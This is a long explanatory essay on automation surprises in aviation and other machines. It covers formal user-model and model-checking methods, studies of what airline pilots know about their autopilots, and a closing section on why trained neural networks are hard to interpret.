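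The fourth was an error. According to the passage, a user who opens the door during cooking must close it and press Start to continue, but in the model of the oven, cooking resumes as soon as the door closes. Another sentence in the same manual is more accurate, so a careful reader would have found two incompatible instructions and could only have chosen between them by trying the oven.

Full control has limits even in theory. Combéfis acknowledges that it does not cover every kind of automation surprise, and it assumes that the operator never misses an observation, which would be difficult for a crew dealing with a stall warning. It also ignores timing. A command counts as possible if the system will accept it after some internal actions, so a button that starts working in ten seconds satisfies the condition as well as one that works now.

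### Making the model as small as possible

If a system has no hidden behaviour, a complete copy of its design gives full control of it and so passes the test, but nobody could learn the whole design. The useful problem is to find the smallest description that still passes, which a computer can do by merging states.

Two states can merge if an operator can always treat them alike, which means that the same commands must be available after every sequence of events that both states can follow. The observations may differ. If one state can be followed by a beep and the other by a flash, an operator in the merged state should expect either. One of the algorithms starts with coarse groups of states and keeps splitting any group whose members differ in a way that matters. Another builds a guess at the user model and improves it by checking, for one sequence of events after another, whether the model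 must include the sequence, may include it or must leave it out.

The two flight director switches on a Boeing 777 show how much a user model can leave out. The flight director displays steering guidance, and the captain and first officer each have a switch for it, so there are four possible settings. Since either pilot can flip a switch at any time, the user model merges all four settings into one and includes only the fact that both switches always work.

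A system may have more than one smallest model. For example, state C may be able to merge with either B or D, even though B and D cannot merge with each other. Grouping C with B then gives one model and grouping it with D gives another, equally small and sufficient. Two instructors could therefore teach different but correct accounts of the same machine.

For some systems, no model works. Combéfis analysed a video recorder with 1,088 states that rewinds automatically at the end of the tape. If the user presses Play with very little tape left, a moment later the recorder may still be playing or may already be rewinding. Pause works only during play, and no signal shows the user which state the recorder is in. The program reports this failure and the sequence of events that leads to it, and the designer can fix it by adding a signal for the switch to rewind. Combéfis also mentions, but did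 not pursue, the possibility that a well-trained operator who knows a command is uncertain at that point can avoid using it.

He then tried the method on a NASA model of the Boeing 777 autopilot, which covered much of the real autopilot's behaviour in 38 logic tables. The method did not scale to this model, as Combéfis and colleagues also report. The program had to list every combination of values that the autopilot's variables could take, and even a trimmed version of the model had 25 variables. Two values for each would already make more than 33 million combinations, and many of the variables were numbers with long ranges, such as headings.

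Combéfis therefore analysed fragments. The largest successful one combined parts of the speed and heading controls, with the selected speed limited to five values, from 248 to 252 knots, and headings to a similarly narrow band. It had 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions between them. The smallest user model had 25 states and 180 transitions, a reduction of more than 99 per cent, because the pilot could ignore most of the distinctions between states. This is encouraging, but part of the reduction may come from the artificially narrow range of speeds and headings, and a real flight involves a much wider range.

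He also varied what the pilot could see. Displaying the target speed shrank the model from 25 states to 21. Displaying every variable in the fragment, except those that record the logic's own status, shrank it to a single state, because the pilot could read off which commands were available and had nothing to remember. But that state had 10,270 transitions, each specifying what the pilot could do for a certain combination of displayed values. The number of states is therefore a fair measure of how much an operator must keep track of, but not of how hard the machine is to use. Showing more sometimes made the model larger, too. Displaying the selected heading increased it to 146 states, presumably because the model then had to predict the displayed value as well.

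### Searching for the surprise

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, built a search for the places where the user model fails, leaving open where that model came from. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes the system as one finite state machine and the operator's idea of it as another. He gives both to a model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach.

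The search begins with both descriptions in their starting states. The program applies each possible next event to both and records every new pair of states that results. For each pair, it checks whether the two states agree on whatever the analyst has chosen, such as whether the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude. It repeats this from every new pair until no new ones appear. If it finds a disagreement, it prints the events that led there, which show a designer or instructor how a pilot would be surprised.

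Rushby tried this method on a surprise in the MD-88 airliner that pilots call "kill the capture". As with the vertical speed wheel, an adjustment during the level-off cancels the level-off, and the aircraft flies through its target altitude. The model checker found this sequence from the two descriptions. People already knew about the surprise, so the case shows that the method can find a real problem, but it is weaker evidence of how many unknown problems the method would find.

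The search is only as good as the model of the operator's understanding that it compares with the machine. Rushby suggests taking this model from human-factors experts, from training material, or from a simple requirement that the machine behave consistently. If the model comes from training material, a mismatch with the machine means that the training is wrong or incomplete. Researchers still have to question and test pilots to learn what they actually believe. Rushby presents model checking as a tool for psychologists, not a replacement for them. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined model checking with simulation to find problems between pilots and automation early in design.

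An exhaustive search can find problems like one in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine involved in fatal accidents between 1985 and 1987. The machine could deliver a weak electron beam directly, or X-rays through a device that spread them out. In the simplified model that Combéfis discusses, an operator selects X-rays by mistake, goes back, selects the electron beam, confirms and fires. The spreader moves away at once, but the beam takes eight seconds to change over. An operator who finishes within those eight seconds gives the patient X-rays with no spreader in place, while one who works more slowly never notices a problem. When Combéfis hid the eight-second change from the operator in his version, the program could find no user model that kept track of the beam, and it printed a sequence of selections and corrections that showed why.

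### What pressing the buttons cannot reveal

All of these methods begin with a description of the machine's insides. Operators seldom have one, and beyond the manual they learn mostly by using the machine and watching it. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out how much someone can learn this way. He imagined an experimenter who can press buttons on a sealed box and watch a lamp.

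Two boxes may differ inside and still respond identically to every possible sequence of button presses, in which case no outside experiment can tell them apart. At best, an experimenter can work out the smallest machine that would behave the same way, but not how the actual box is built. For example, a 737 MAX whose MCAS reads one angle-of-attack sensor and one whose MCAS compares two would fly practically alike as long as both sensors worked, so pilots could have flown the aircraft for years without learning which kind they had.

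Moore also showed that an experimenter who knows everything about a machine's design may still be unable to find out what state it was in at the start. He proved it with a machine of four states, here called A, B, C and D, with two buttons and a lamp that lights only in D:

| State | Button 0 leads to | Button 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | D | C |
| B | A | C |
| C | D | D |
| D | B | B |

Suppose the lamp is dark, so the machine is in state A, B or C. One button press is enough to distinguish any two of these states. Button 0 lights the lamp from A or C but not from B, and button 1 lights it from C but not from A. But if the machine started in A, an experimenter who doesn't already know this can't find it out. Pressing 0 sends A and C to the same state, and after that nothing can reveal which of them it was. Pressing 1 does the same to A and B. The experimenter has to choose one button,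 and either choice destroys some of the evidence. According to *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, this is a discrete counterpart of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring a particle's position disturbs its velocity.

With two identical boxes in the same starting state, the experimenter could press 0 on one and 1 on the other, and the two answers together would identify that state. A crew in flight has only one aircraft. Moore's result therefore bears on the fourth question that pilots ask about automation, how the aircraft got into its present mode. If the crew presses a few buttons to find out, the machine may lose the information needed to answer the question, unless something has kept a log.

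A machine's present state is easier to determine than its past state. Moore showed that if every two states of a machine can be told apart, an experimenter with the full table can always determine the state the machine ends up in. This takes at most n(n − 1)/2 presses for a machine with n states, or six for the four-state machine. But an operator who has only the manual does not have the table this method requires.

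Without the table, the experimenter has a harder problem. Imagine a control panel with ten buttons that behaves as its manual describes, except that one sequence of six presses makes it do something else. There are one million possible six-press sequences, so trying them one after another would take up to six million presses, or 69 days at one press a second. If the panel checks the latest six presses after each new one, the sequences can overlap, and a carefully arranged string of 1,000,005 presses contains them all and takes a little under twelve days to enter. If the sequence had seven presses, the search would take about ten times as long, and if it had twelve, more than 30,000 years.

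Ordinary use is a far weaker test than this. Someone who pressed buttons at random a thousand times a day would have about a 30 per cent chance of hitting the six-press code in a year. An operator who performs the same twenty tasks every day may never hit it, and after ten years will be quite sure they know the panel. The Therac-25 had something close to such a code, which had to be entered within a time limit, and its operators found it by accident.

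The panel can be simple, with only seven states, one for each number of correct presses so far and one for the completed code. An engineer with the design would find the code in a minute. An experimenter who can only press the buttons cannot even be sure when to stop, because a million failures are just as compatible with a seven-press code as with no code at all. Moore proved that for any experiment on any machine, there is a different machine that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from the first. The search can end only if there is a limit on the machine's size, which has to come from someone who knows how it is built.

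Operators can work with machines they don't fully understand by assuming that each machine does what its makers intended. This assumption is usually right, but it doesn't help where the makers made a mistake.

### What a sufficient model guarantees

An operator who has a full-control model, remembers it and notices every signal will never try a command that the machine does not accept, and will never see it do something the model did not allow for. Operating a machine safely therefore does not always require understanding how it works inside. The driver with four states in mind and the pilot with 25 do not need to know the rest.

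The guarantee holds for the machine as the engineers described it, so it applies to the real machine only as far as their description is accurate. If they left out the six-press code, the computer will produce a user model that leaves it out too. The model also covers only what the machine will do, not whether that is wise, so a crew can predict every mode change correctly and still be heading for the wrong runway.

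Failed components cause the most trouble because engineers usually start by describing a machine that works. On a 737 MAX with working sensors, MCAS would rarely act, and pilots could predict most of what they needed to in normal flight without knowing about it. Reducing that description to a user model might well have removed MCAS, which is roughly what Boeing did to the manual. If the description included a stuck angle-of-attack sensor, the user model would have to include MCAS, because pilots could not otherwise predict the repeated nose-down trim.

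Engineers can include failures in the description, but this multiplies the number of states in a machine that may already be too large to analyse. Twenty components that may each be working or broken have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Allowing for only one failure at a time reduces these to 21 and would have covered the bad sensor on the MAX. Technion's publication list *Human Machine interaction (Interfaces and Procedures)* includes separate papers by Heymann, Degani and Barshi on emergency procedures and recovery sequences, from 2005 and 2007.

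A broken indicator is harder to deal with than a broken part, because it makes the operator's evidence unreliable. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, use the example of a car with a warning lamp for low brake fluid. If the lamp is reliable and unlit, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level, though not whether it is leaking. If the lamp itself may fail, it could be unlit because there is enough fluid or because the fluid is low and the lamp is dead. The driver cannot tell which, and no training about brakes will change that. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while the control panel showed it as closed. The operators relied on the panel, and one reactor partly melted down.

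Moses and Shamo accept that an operator's knowledge of a complex system will always be incomplete, but they require it to be true and sufficient to recognise when the system is behaving in a way its specification forbids. A minimal user model can fail the second requirement because of the detail it leaves out. A driver who has merged H1, H2 and H3 into "high" can predict every gear change, but will not notice if the transmission sticks in H1, because the model does not distinguish that from normal driving. Mechanics need the details that such a reduction removes, and so do pilots who have to work out in flight which part has failed.

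## What pilots know about their autopilots

A user model describes what a pilot would need to know, but a real pilot may know less or believe something different. Researchers have studied what pilots know by sending them questionnaires, questioning them in simulators, asking them to explain surprising events and reading their incident reports. Most pilots handle the automation well in ordinary flight, but many cannot predict what it will do in conditions they rarely meet, and some don't realize this until someone asks them.

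### What pilots say about their own knowledge

More than half of the experienced Boeing 757 pilots in Wiener's surveys were still surprised by the automation, but only about 20 per cent agreed that the flight management system (FMS) had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. They sent out 887 questionnaires and got 135 back. Of those who replied, 67 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that there were modes or features they did not understand.

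Sarter and Woods write that these ratings basically replicate Wiener's. That is fair for the surprises, but the share of pilots admitting that they did not understand something had more than doubled. Experience may account for part of the increase. The 737 pilots averaged only 944 hours on the aircraft. Among the 37 with at least 1,200 hours, 67 per cent denied having gaps in their understanding, against 28 per cent of those with fewer. Having flown another aircraft with a "glass cockpit" (an FMS and computer-driven displays) seems to have mattered too. Of the pilots new to glass cockpits, 54 per cent said there were things they did not understand, compared with 11 per cent of the 19 who had flown one before.

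Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with complaints about the FMS may have been more likely to do so. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the 752 who didn't reply. The descriptions of incidents are more useful, because even a biased sample can show what kinds of trouble exist.

Of these reports, 54 concerned typing data into the FMS. Three slightly different versions of its software were in service during the survey, and they required different formats for entering an altitude restriction on the approach. An entry that worked on one aircraft could therefore fail on another. A pilot who used the wrong format got the message "Invalid Entry", which didn't show the correct format. These errors often happened under time pressure, and some contributed to an aircraft missing its assigned altitude.

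The largest category concerned VNAV and included 38 reports about how it calculates a descent. In 25 of these, pilots said they could not see how the computer worked out the path. Unable to picture the intended descent, they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to stay on it. In nine reports, the aircraft reached the calculated start of the descent and flew on level. This happened to the crew with the stale cruise altitude, but it can also happen more simply, when a pilot forgets to select a lower altitude on the mode control panel. The selected altitude overrides the stored plan as a protection, so the aircraft stays at cruise altitude and slows down.

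In 28 reports, pilots described mode changes they had not commanded, mostly the switch from vertical speed to level change. Nine more reports came from pilots who expected an entry on one page of the FMS to carry over to another. For example, a pilot lowers the cruise speed, but the aircraft speeds up at the start of the descent because the descent page still holds the original, higher speed.

In 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward put 15 of Wiener's statements to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a different airline, for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*. They sent 2,909 questionnaires and got 562 usable replies. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the statement about surprises averaged 3.37, slightly lower than in Wiener's surveys. The statement about modes and features the pilot did not understand averaged 2.48, which is mild disagreement. Pilots with more hours in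 automated aircraft agreed less with both statements.

Hutchins and his colleagues also looked at which answers tended to go together. In one pattern, pilots agreed both that the automation helps them stay ahead of the aircraft and that it causes surprises and has modes they do not understand. To these pilots the automation works well, but they do not know why. The researchers connected this with a word they had heard from pilots in interviews, "magic".

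Answers like these may reflect what pilots tell one another as much as what they have seen for themselves. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a follow-up by the same group, reports interviews with pilots who were about to train on the Airbus A320 and had never flown it. They expressed the same concerns whether or not they had flown other automated aircraft. Based on the interviews alone, the researchers predicted the distribution of answers to ten of the survey statements and got nine right, though the score is less impressive because they already had the survey results. Still, they seem right to conclude that a survey mixes shared belief with experience, and that separating the two requires another kind of evidence.

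### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods had meanwhile observed 15 training sessions with ten crews who were moving to the 737-300. The crews soon learned what Sarter and Woods call "recipes" for standard tasks, and in the later sessions their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system fit together. A pilot could often describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off but could not apply this to an aborted one, an example of what educational psychologists call inert knowledge.

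In the main study, twenty pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in an FMS training simulator, with an instructor acting as both the other pilot and air traffic control. Fourteen had line experience in glass cockpits, averaging 1,011 hours, and six were finishing their training. Sarter and Woods built the flight around the kinds of problems pilots had reported in the survey. They staged some of these during the flight and asked about others in its quiet phases.

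On routine work the pilots did well. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with changing the route, flying a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. Questions about less usual situations produced very different results:

| What Sarter and Woods asked for | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnecting the autothrottle when aborting a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
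| Both of the main thrust annunciations during take-off | 5 |
| The height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave approach mode | 3 |
| How the FMS controls speed in a VNAV path descent | 9 |
| How it controls speed in a VNAV speed descent | 8 |

The question about the aborted take-off came just before the pilots received their take-off clearance. Sixteen of them said they would pull the thrust levers back, apply reverse thrust and brake. This is right at high speed, but at 40 knots the pilot also needs to disengage the autothrottle. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, explains that below 64 knots the autothrottle is in a mode called N1, in which it moves the levers forward to the take-off setting. Pulling them back does not disengage it, so when the pilot lets go, the levers move forward again and the engines return towards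 take-off thrust while the pilot is trying to stop. At 64 knots the mode changes to THR HOLD. The autothrottle then stops moving the levers, and pulling them to idle switches it off.

When Sarter and Woods asked directly about disconnecting the autothrottle, three of the 16 pilots realised that they had left it out. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. Of the four pilots who had given the right answer at once, one thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it. The pilots who had proposed holding the levers later argued that this would have been enough. They were probably right, but a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them.

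An abort at 40 knots is less dangerous than one near take-off speed, so the result matters more for what it shows about pilots' knowledge than for the danger involved. According to Javaux, simulator training concentrates on high-speed aborts, where pulling the levers back is enough. The pilots had apparently learned a correct procedure without learning when it doesn't work.

Leaving approach mode could be more urgent, for example if air traffic control suddenly tells the crew to turn and hold their altitude to avoid another aircraft. In this mode the autopilot follows two radio beams to the runway, the localizer for direction and the glideslope for height. Once it has captured both beams, pressing the button for a different mode does nothing. The pilot has to press the take-off/go-around switches, retune the navigation radio, or turn off the autopilot and both flight directors.

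Seven pilots knew none of these methods, and another seven named at least one that works and at least one that does not. Six thought pressing the approach button again would get them out of approach mode, and five expected a new vertical mode to replace the old one. Since 13 of the 20 knew at least one effective method, most would have got out of the mode eventually. But with another aircraft approaching, a pilot would have little time for failed attempts. Six reports in the earlier survey described pilots being unable to leave approach mode when they needed to, and one crew ended up turning off all the automatic flight systems.

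For the last of these events, Sarter and Woods cut the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. A warning flag appeared only on a small standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time them, so "several minutes" is an observer's impression. When asked about the consequences of losing the signal, 54 per cent of the pilots answered correctly. Only 15 per cent knew that a loss below 1,500 feet would disconnect the autopilots. These percentages match seven and two pilots out of 13, so apparently not all 20 answered.

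Experience helped pilots operate the system. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to engage a mode that would use the new targets they had entered, compared with only two of the 14 experienced pilots. The experienced pilots also adapted their choice of mode more to the situation. For an unexpected descent at high altitude, where there was time to type, 79 per cent of them used VNAV, whereas most of the trainees used the simpler level change mode. But the two groups' performance showed major differences on only three tasks. Pilots had evidently learned from line flying how to use the automation, but not much about its exceptions.

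Several pilots had not known they had these gaps. One said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that pilots overestimate their knowledge because they can keep to a few familiar methods and seldom get into situations that would expose a mistake. If so, the ratings in surveys understate the problem.

Sarter and Woods tested only 20 volunteers. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 16 out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. They also chose the events to expose known weaknesses, so the failure rates don't measure how often pilots make these mistakes in service. Many of the answers were spoken descriptions, and a pilot who leaves out a step when talking might still take it on the runway. The aborted take-off gives little reason to expect this, though, because most of the pilots did not understand why the step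 was necessary.

### Asking pilots to explain

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe later tested understanding more directly in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They described five events in which working automation did something unexpected, and asked airline pilots to give as many possible causes as they could. The researchers collected 202 questionnaires and used 178. All of the pilots explained the event after take-off, and half explained each of the other four.

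| Event | Cause | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies through the localizer beam and turns back to it | The turn is too sharp for the aircraft's speed and permitted bank | 83% |
| The pilot selects a new altitude below the aircraft, which keeps climbing | The autopilot has begun to capture the old altitude and does not respond to the new one | 49% |
| The pilot selects a turn just after take-off, but the aircraft flies straight on | The autopilot keeps to the take-off track up to a certain height, which most aircraft do not display | 48% |
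| The crew enter a new runway, but the aircraft keeps its heading | The change has left a gap in the stored route | 29% |
| The aircraft misses an altitude restriction during a VNAV descent | Its position, height and speed put the restriction out of reach, and the crew may get no warning | 21% |

The abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 per cent, but those are counts of pilots from the results table.

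Mauro and colleagues suggest that pilots understand the automation less as it becomes more complex. Pilots can explain the first event because they would also overshoot the beam if they flew by hand at that angle. The next two have no counterpart in manual flight. To explain the last two, pilots must know how the computer stores a route and calculates with it, which they cannot see from the cockpit. This ranking is a reasonable interpretation, but the researchers worked it out from the results rather than predicting it beforehand.

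The captains had on average about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,100, but neither rank, nor hours, nor where a pilot had learned about automation predicted who could explain the events. Yet only eight pilots said they knew little about automation. In the 1998 survey by Hutchins and colleagues, the pilots with the most hours in automated aircraft reported the fewest surprises and gaps. The two groups of pilots were different, but together the results suggest that pilots grow more confident with hours without getting better at explaining such events.

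Some of the low scores probably have other causes. The researchers counted a blank answer as wrong, and the aircraft in a story was not always the type the pilot flew. The story about the missed restriction was very short, so the pilots had to guess at the circumstances. A pilot may also know how to recover from an event without being able to explain it. A few of the answers proposed a fix but gave no cause.

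### Why rare conditions drop out

Most of the questions these pilots got wrong involve an exception to a familiar rule. Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, tried to explain why pilots forget these exceptions. He first wrote out the rules for changes into and out of four of the 737 autopilot's modes, and found 44. He estimated that the whole autopilot has more than 100, or even 200. The operations manual was sometimes incomplete or wrong, so he also had to use a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer, and simulator sessions.

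His explanation depends on two frequencies. One is how often a rule comes into use. The other is how often a particular condition in the rule is true when the pilot uses it. Take the rule for altitude hold, which levels the aircraft at its present height:

*If the autopilot is not following the glideslope, and the pilot presses the altitude hold switch, altitude hold engages.*

Pilots use this rule several times on a normal flight, so they remember it well. But they rarely try to level off while following the glideslope, so the rule's first condition is nearly always true. If that condition fails once in 1,000 presses, a pilot who remembers only "press the switch and the aircraft levels off" will be right the other 999 times, with less to remember. Javaux argues that pilots end up remembering the shorter version. When the exception arises, the pilot presses the switch repeatedly and nothing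 happens.

Pilots can completely forget a rule that rarely applies. For example, the autopilot switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode only when the aircraft cannot hold the selected rate within its speed limits. Some pilots do not know this rule, so they do not expect the change and may not notice it.

Pilots also fill gaps in their knowledge by generalising. In several climbing modes, the autopilot levels off at the target altitude, and some pilots assume it does the same in go-around mode, which they use to climb away from an abandoned landing. With two autopilots engaged, however, the aircraft levels off in this mode only if the target was more than 1,000 feet above it when the go-around began and the stabiliser is in a suitable position. Otherwise, it climbs through the target. A pilot may never see this happen, because go-arounds are rare and both conditions are usually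 met.

Exceptions are also harder to act on. To hold altitude while following the glideslope, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors, re-engage the autopilot and then press the altitude hold switch. The pilot must remember the original aim throughout, in a busy phase of flight. The approach-mode question was therefore hard for two reasons, which fits the poor results.

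Javaux's account explains the pattern well, but he built it partly to fit difficulties that Sarter and Woods had already found, and he took his frequencies from instructors' estimates. The better evidence is that he predicted several errors that nobody had reported to him, and instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena then confirmed them. He still planned to test the predictions with questionnaires and in simulators.

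In the simulator study by Sarter and Woods, the six trainees did not remember the exceptions better than the experienced pilots did. None of the six knew what happens when the selected rate of climb is too high, although nine of the 14 experienced pilots did. This is a difficulty for Javaux, because if pilots learn the exceptions in training and forget them in service, the trainees should have remembered them better. Six pilots are too few to settle the matter, but their results suggest that training had never fixed some of the exceptions in memory. Javaux's account can allow for this, since it depends on how often a pilot meets a condition, in training as well as in service.

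Boeing's human-factors group took a similar view of training in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a set of slides. The slides list established gaps in pilots' knowledge, including how the automation controls the vertical path and where its "traps" lie. According to Mumaw, training for a new aircraft type covers only the basics and leaves pilots to learn the rest on the job. That is difficult because an airliner gives its crew little feedback on what the automation is doing, no teacher is present, and complex behaviour can look inconsistent.

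The 2013 Asiana 214 accident shows how a gap in a pilot's knowledge of the automation can contribute to a crash. The autothrottle went into HOLD after the pilot pulled the thrust levers to idle. In Javaux's terms, the full rule is that the autothrottle maintains the selected speed when it is on and not in HOLD. A pilot who remembers only the first condition will expect it to maintain the selected speed whenever it is on, and on most approaches it will.

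The 737-300's THR HOLD mode similarly leaves the levers where they are. During take-off they are at high power, so a pilot can forget what the mode does without harm. If the levers are at idle on final approach, the aircraft slows down until somebody adds thrust. The NTSB found that the Asiana pilot misunderstood the system, but this does not show whether he had forgotten the exception or had never properly learned it. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General cited the crash among several recent accidents in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), its review of the growing use of flight deck automation.

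### Newer aircraft and the incident record

The 737-300 is an old design, and some of its peculiarities may have disappeared from later types, but the general problem remains. Sarter and Woods later found similar difficulties on the more highly automated Airbus A320. In an Australian government survey of 5,000 Asia-Pacific pilots, published in 1998, respondents were very positive about automation but still sometimes surprised by it. Some reported having to enter fictitious data to make the system do what they wanted.

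The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which included regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, reported to the FAA on accidents, incidents and normal flights from around the world. It found that pilots still confused modes and sometimes lacked the knowledge to manage the flight path well. The group was particularly concerned about failures that no checklist fully covers, because crews then have to reason from what they know of the system. Equipment added to older aircraft had made this harder by increasing how much crews need to know.

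Sarter and Woods were both members of the group, so it was not entirely independent of the earlier research. It also emphasised that the accident rate was the lowest ever and that automation had contributed to this. Pilots deal with malfunctions and other risks all the time, but accident and incident reports seldom record their successes. The reports can show that gaps in knowledge contribute to accidents, but not how often pilots with the same gaps fly safely.

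Trippe and Mauro's *Understanding Automation Surprise* (2015) examined 558 airline reports from 2012 that mentioned automation. The reports came from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a NASA database of incidents that pilots and others report voluntarily. Of these reports, 234 described an automation surprise. In 64 per cent of these, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews are busiest, and only 13 per cent during cruise.

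Trippe and Mauro could identify what set off the surprise in 213 cases. In two thirds of them it was something the pilots had done, such as entering the wrong data. But in about half of those cases the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another fifth they were dealing with an equipment problem. Pilots were usually the first to notice that something was wrong, but when an aircraft left its course, controllers noticed first in 63 per cent of cases.

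These 234 cases include typing mistakes and lapses of attention as well as gaps in knowledge, so they do not measure how well pilots understand their aircraft. Pilots also choose whether to report, so the figures cannot give a rate per flight. But gaps in knowledge are part of the problem. In a safety bulletin, the reporting system's staff listed inadequate knowledge of what modes do as a common type of mode error.

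Later studies on several types of aircraft have again found that automation still surprises experienced pilots and that descents under VNAV are especially hard for them to understand. The exact results for the aborted take-off and approach mode are less certain, because they come from 20 pilots on the 737-300 and none of the later studies repeated the same questions on a newer aircraft.

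## Trained neural networks, whose procedures nobody wrote

Javaux could track down the autopilot rules that pilots had forgotten, because a programmer had to write each rule before the autopilot could follow it. But with neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, engineers write the program that trains the network, and the training produces the procedures.

The difference matters when a system does something unexpected. If an aircraft drops out of vertical speed mode in a climb, an engineer can look up the condition that triggers the change and compare it with the recorded airspeed. The developers of the model behind a shop's chatbot have no equivalent rule to look up when it tells a customer about a refund policy that does not exist, although they can recover every number the model calculated to produce the answer.

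### Weights in place of rules

A language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by others, called weights, and adds up the results. The last layer gives a score to every token that could come next, and the software picks a high-scoring token, usually with some randomness.

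The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network some text, compares its scores with the token that actually came next, and changes the weights very slightly in the direction that would have raised the right token's score. It repeats this on hundreds of billions of tokens, or even more than a trillion (Liao and Vaughan, 2023, *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*). Further training then rewards the kinds of answers that people or automated graders prefer, but nobody decides what a particular weight should be at any stage.

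Developers know a network's architecture exactly, because they designed it, and they can record any number that passes through it. But they mostly don't know the procedures it has learned. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that modern AI is "grown more than designed". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

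Wood and Rebera count such systems as opaque in principle, partly because there may be nobody who knows which parts of the finished program come from human instructions and which from patterns in the training data. But researchers can sometimes work out a procedure that nobody wrote. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a network trained only to add whole numbers, whose method the researchers worked out and verified completely. They then placed it inside a larger untrained network, which they trained to add and subtract. The larger network reused much of the addition machinery, which made its method easier to check.

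Wood and Rebera exempt some small models from their argument. People can sometimes understand what training produces if the network is small and does one task. Commercial language models are enormous and use the same weights for thousands of tasks.

### The size of the calculation

Consider a model with 70 billion weights, which is well below the size of the largest. To produce one token, it uses each weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition:

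70 billion × 2 = 140 billion operations per token.

A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 4,400 years to compute a single token, and about 1.3 million years to compute a 300-token answer. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces the total, but it is still far more than a person could check.

Size alone does not make a system unreadable. Nobody could repeat an autopilot's arithmetic by hand, but one or two hundred rules determine that arithmetic, and a person could read them in an afternoon. Nobody has found a comparably short description that could replace the 140 billion operations of a language model.

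### Why the numbers do not read as rules

A developer who has all the weights can run the model and reproduce its answers. Trying to understand how it produces them by checking what kind of text activates each neuron, an individual unit inside the network's layers, works poorly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a typical neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over a combination of them. They call this superposition.

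A made-up example with two neurons and three concepts shows how it can work:

| Concept present in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 |
| French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can test for a concept by multiplying the two readings by that concept's pair of numbers and adding the results. On a French text, the test for French gives (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1. The tests for cooking and law both give about −0.5. If the network treats negative results as zero, only French remains, so two neurons can represent three concepts without confusing them.

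An engineer who watches only neuron 1, however, sees the same value, −0.5, for French and for law. A weight attached to that neuron affects the handling of all three concepts, so nobody could label it with a meaning of its own. If a text is about French cooking law, the three pairs add up to zero and all three concepts are lost, a flaw that would be hard to guess from ordinary use. A network can tolerate this as long as few texts involve many of its concepts at once.

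In a real model, the same puzzle involves millions of concepts spread over many layers. A weight has an effect only in combination with many others, unlike a line of autopilot code that compares airspeed with a limit, which means the same thing wherever an engineer reads it.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability research tries to work out from a network's weights and internal activity how it computes its outputs. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing part of the computation behind a single answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed it on a smaller model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released the previous October. They proceeded as follows:

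1. They trained a more readable network to imitate part of the original. In place of neurons it has 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at any time.
2. They looked at the texts that activate a feature and gave it a rough label, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 9".
3. For one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer. They drew the result as a graph and removed the minor connections.
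4. They went back to the original model, suppressed or replaced some of the features, and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

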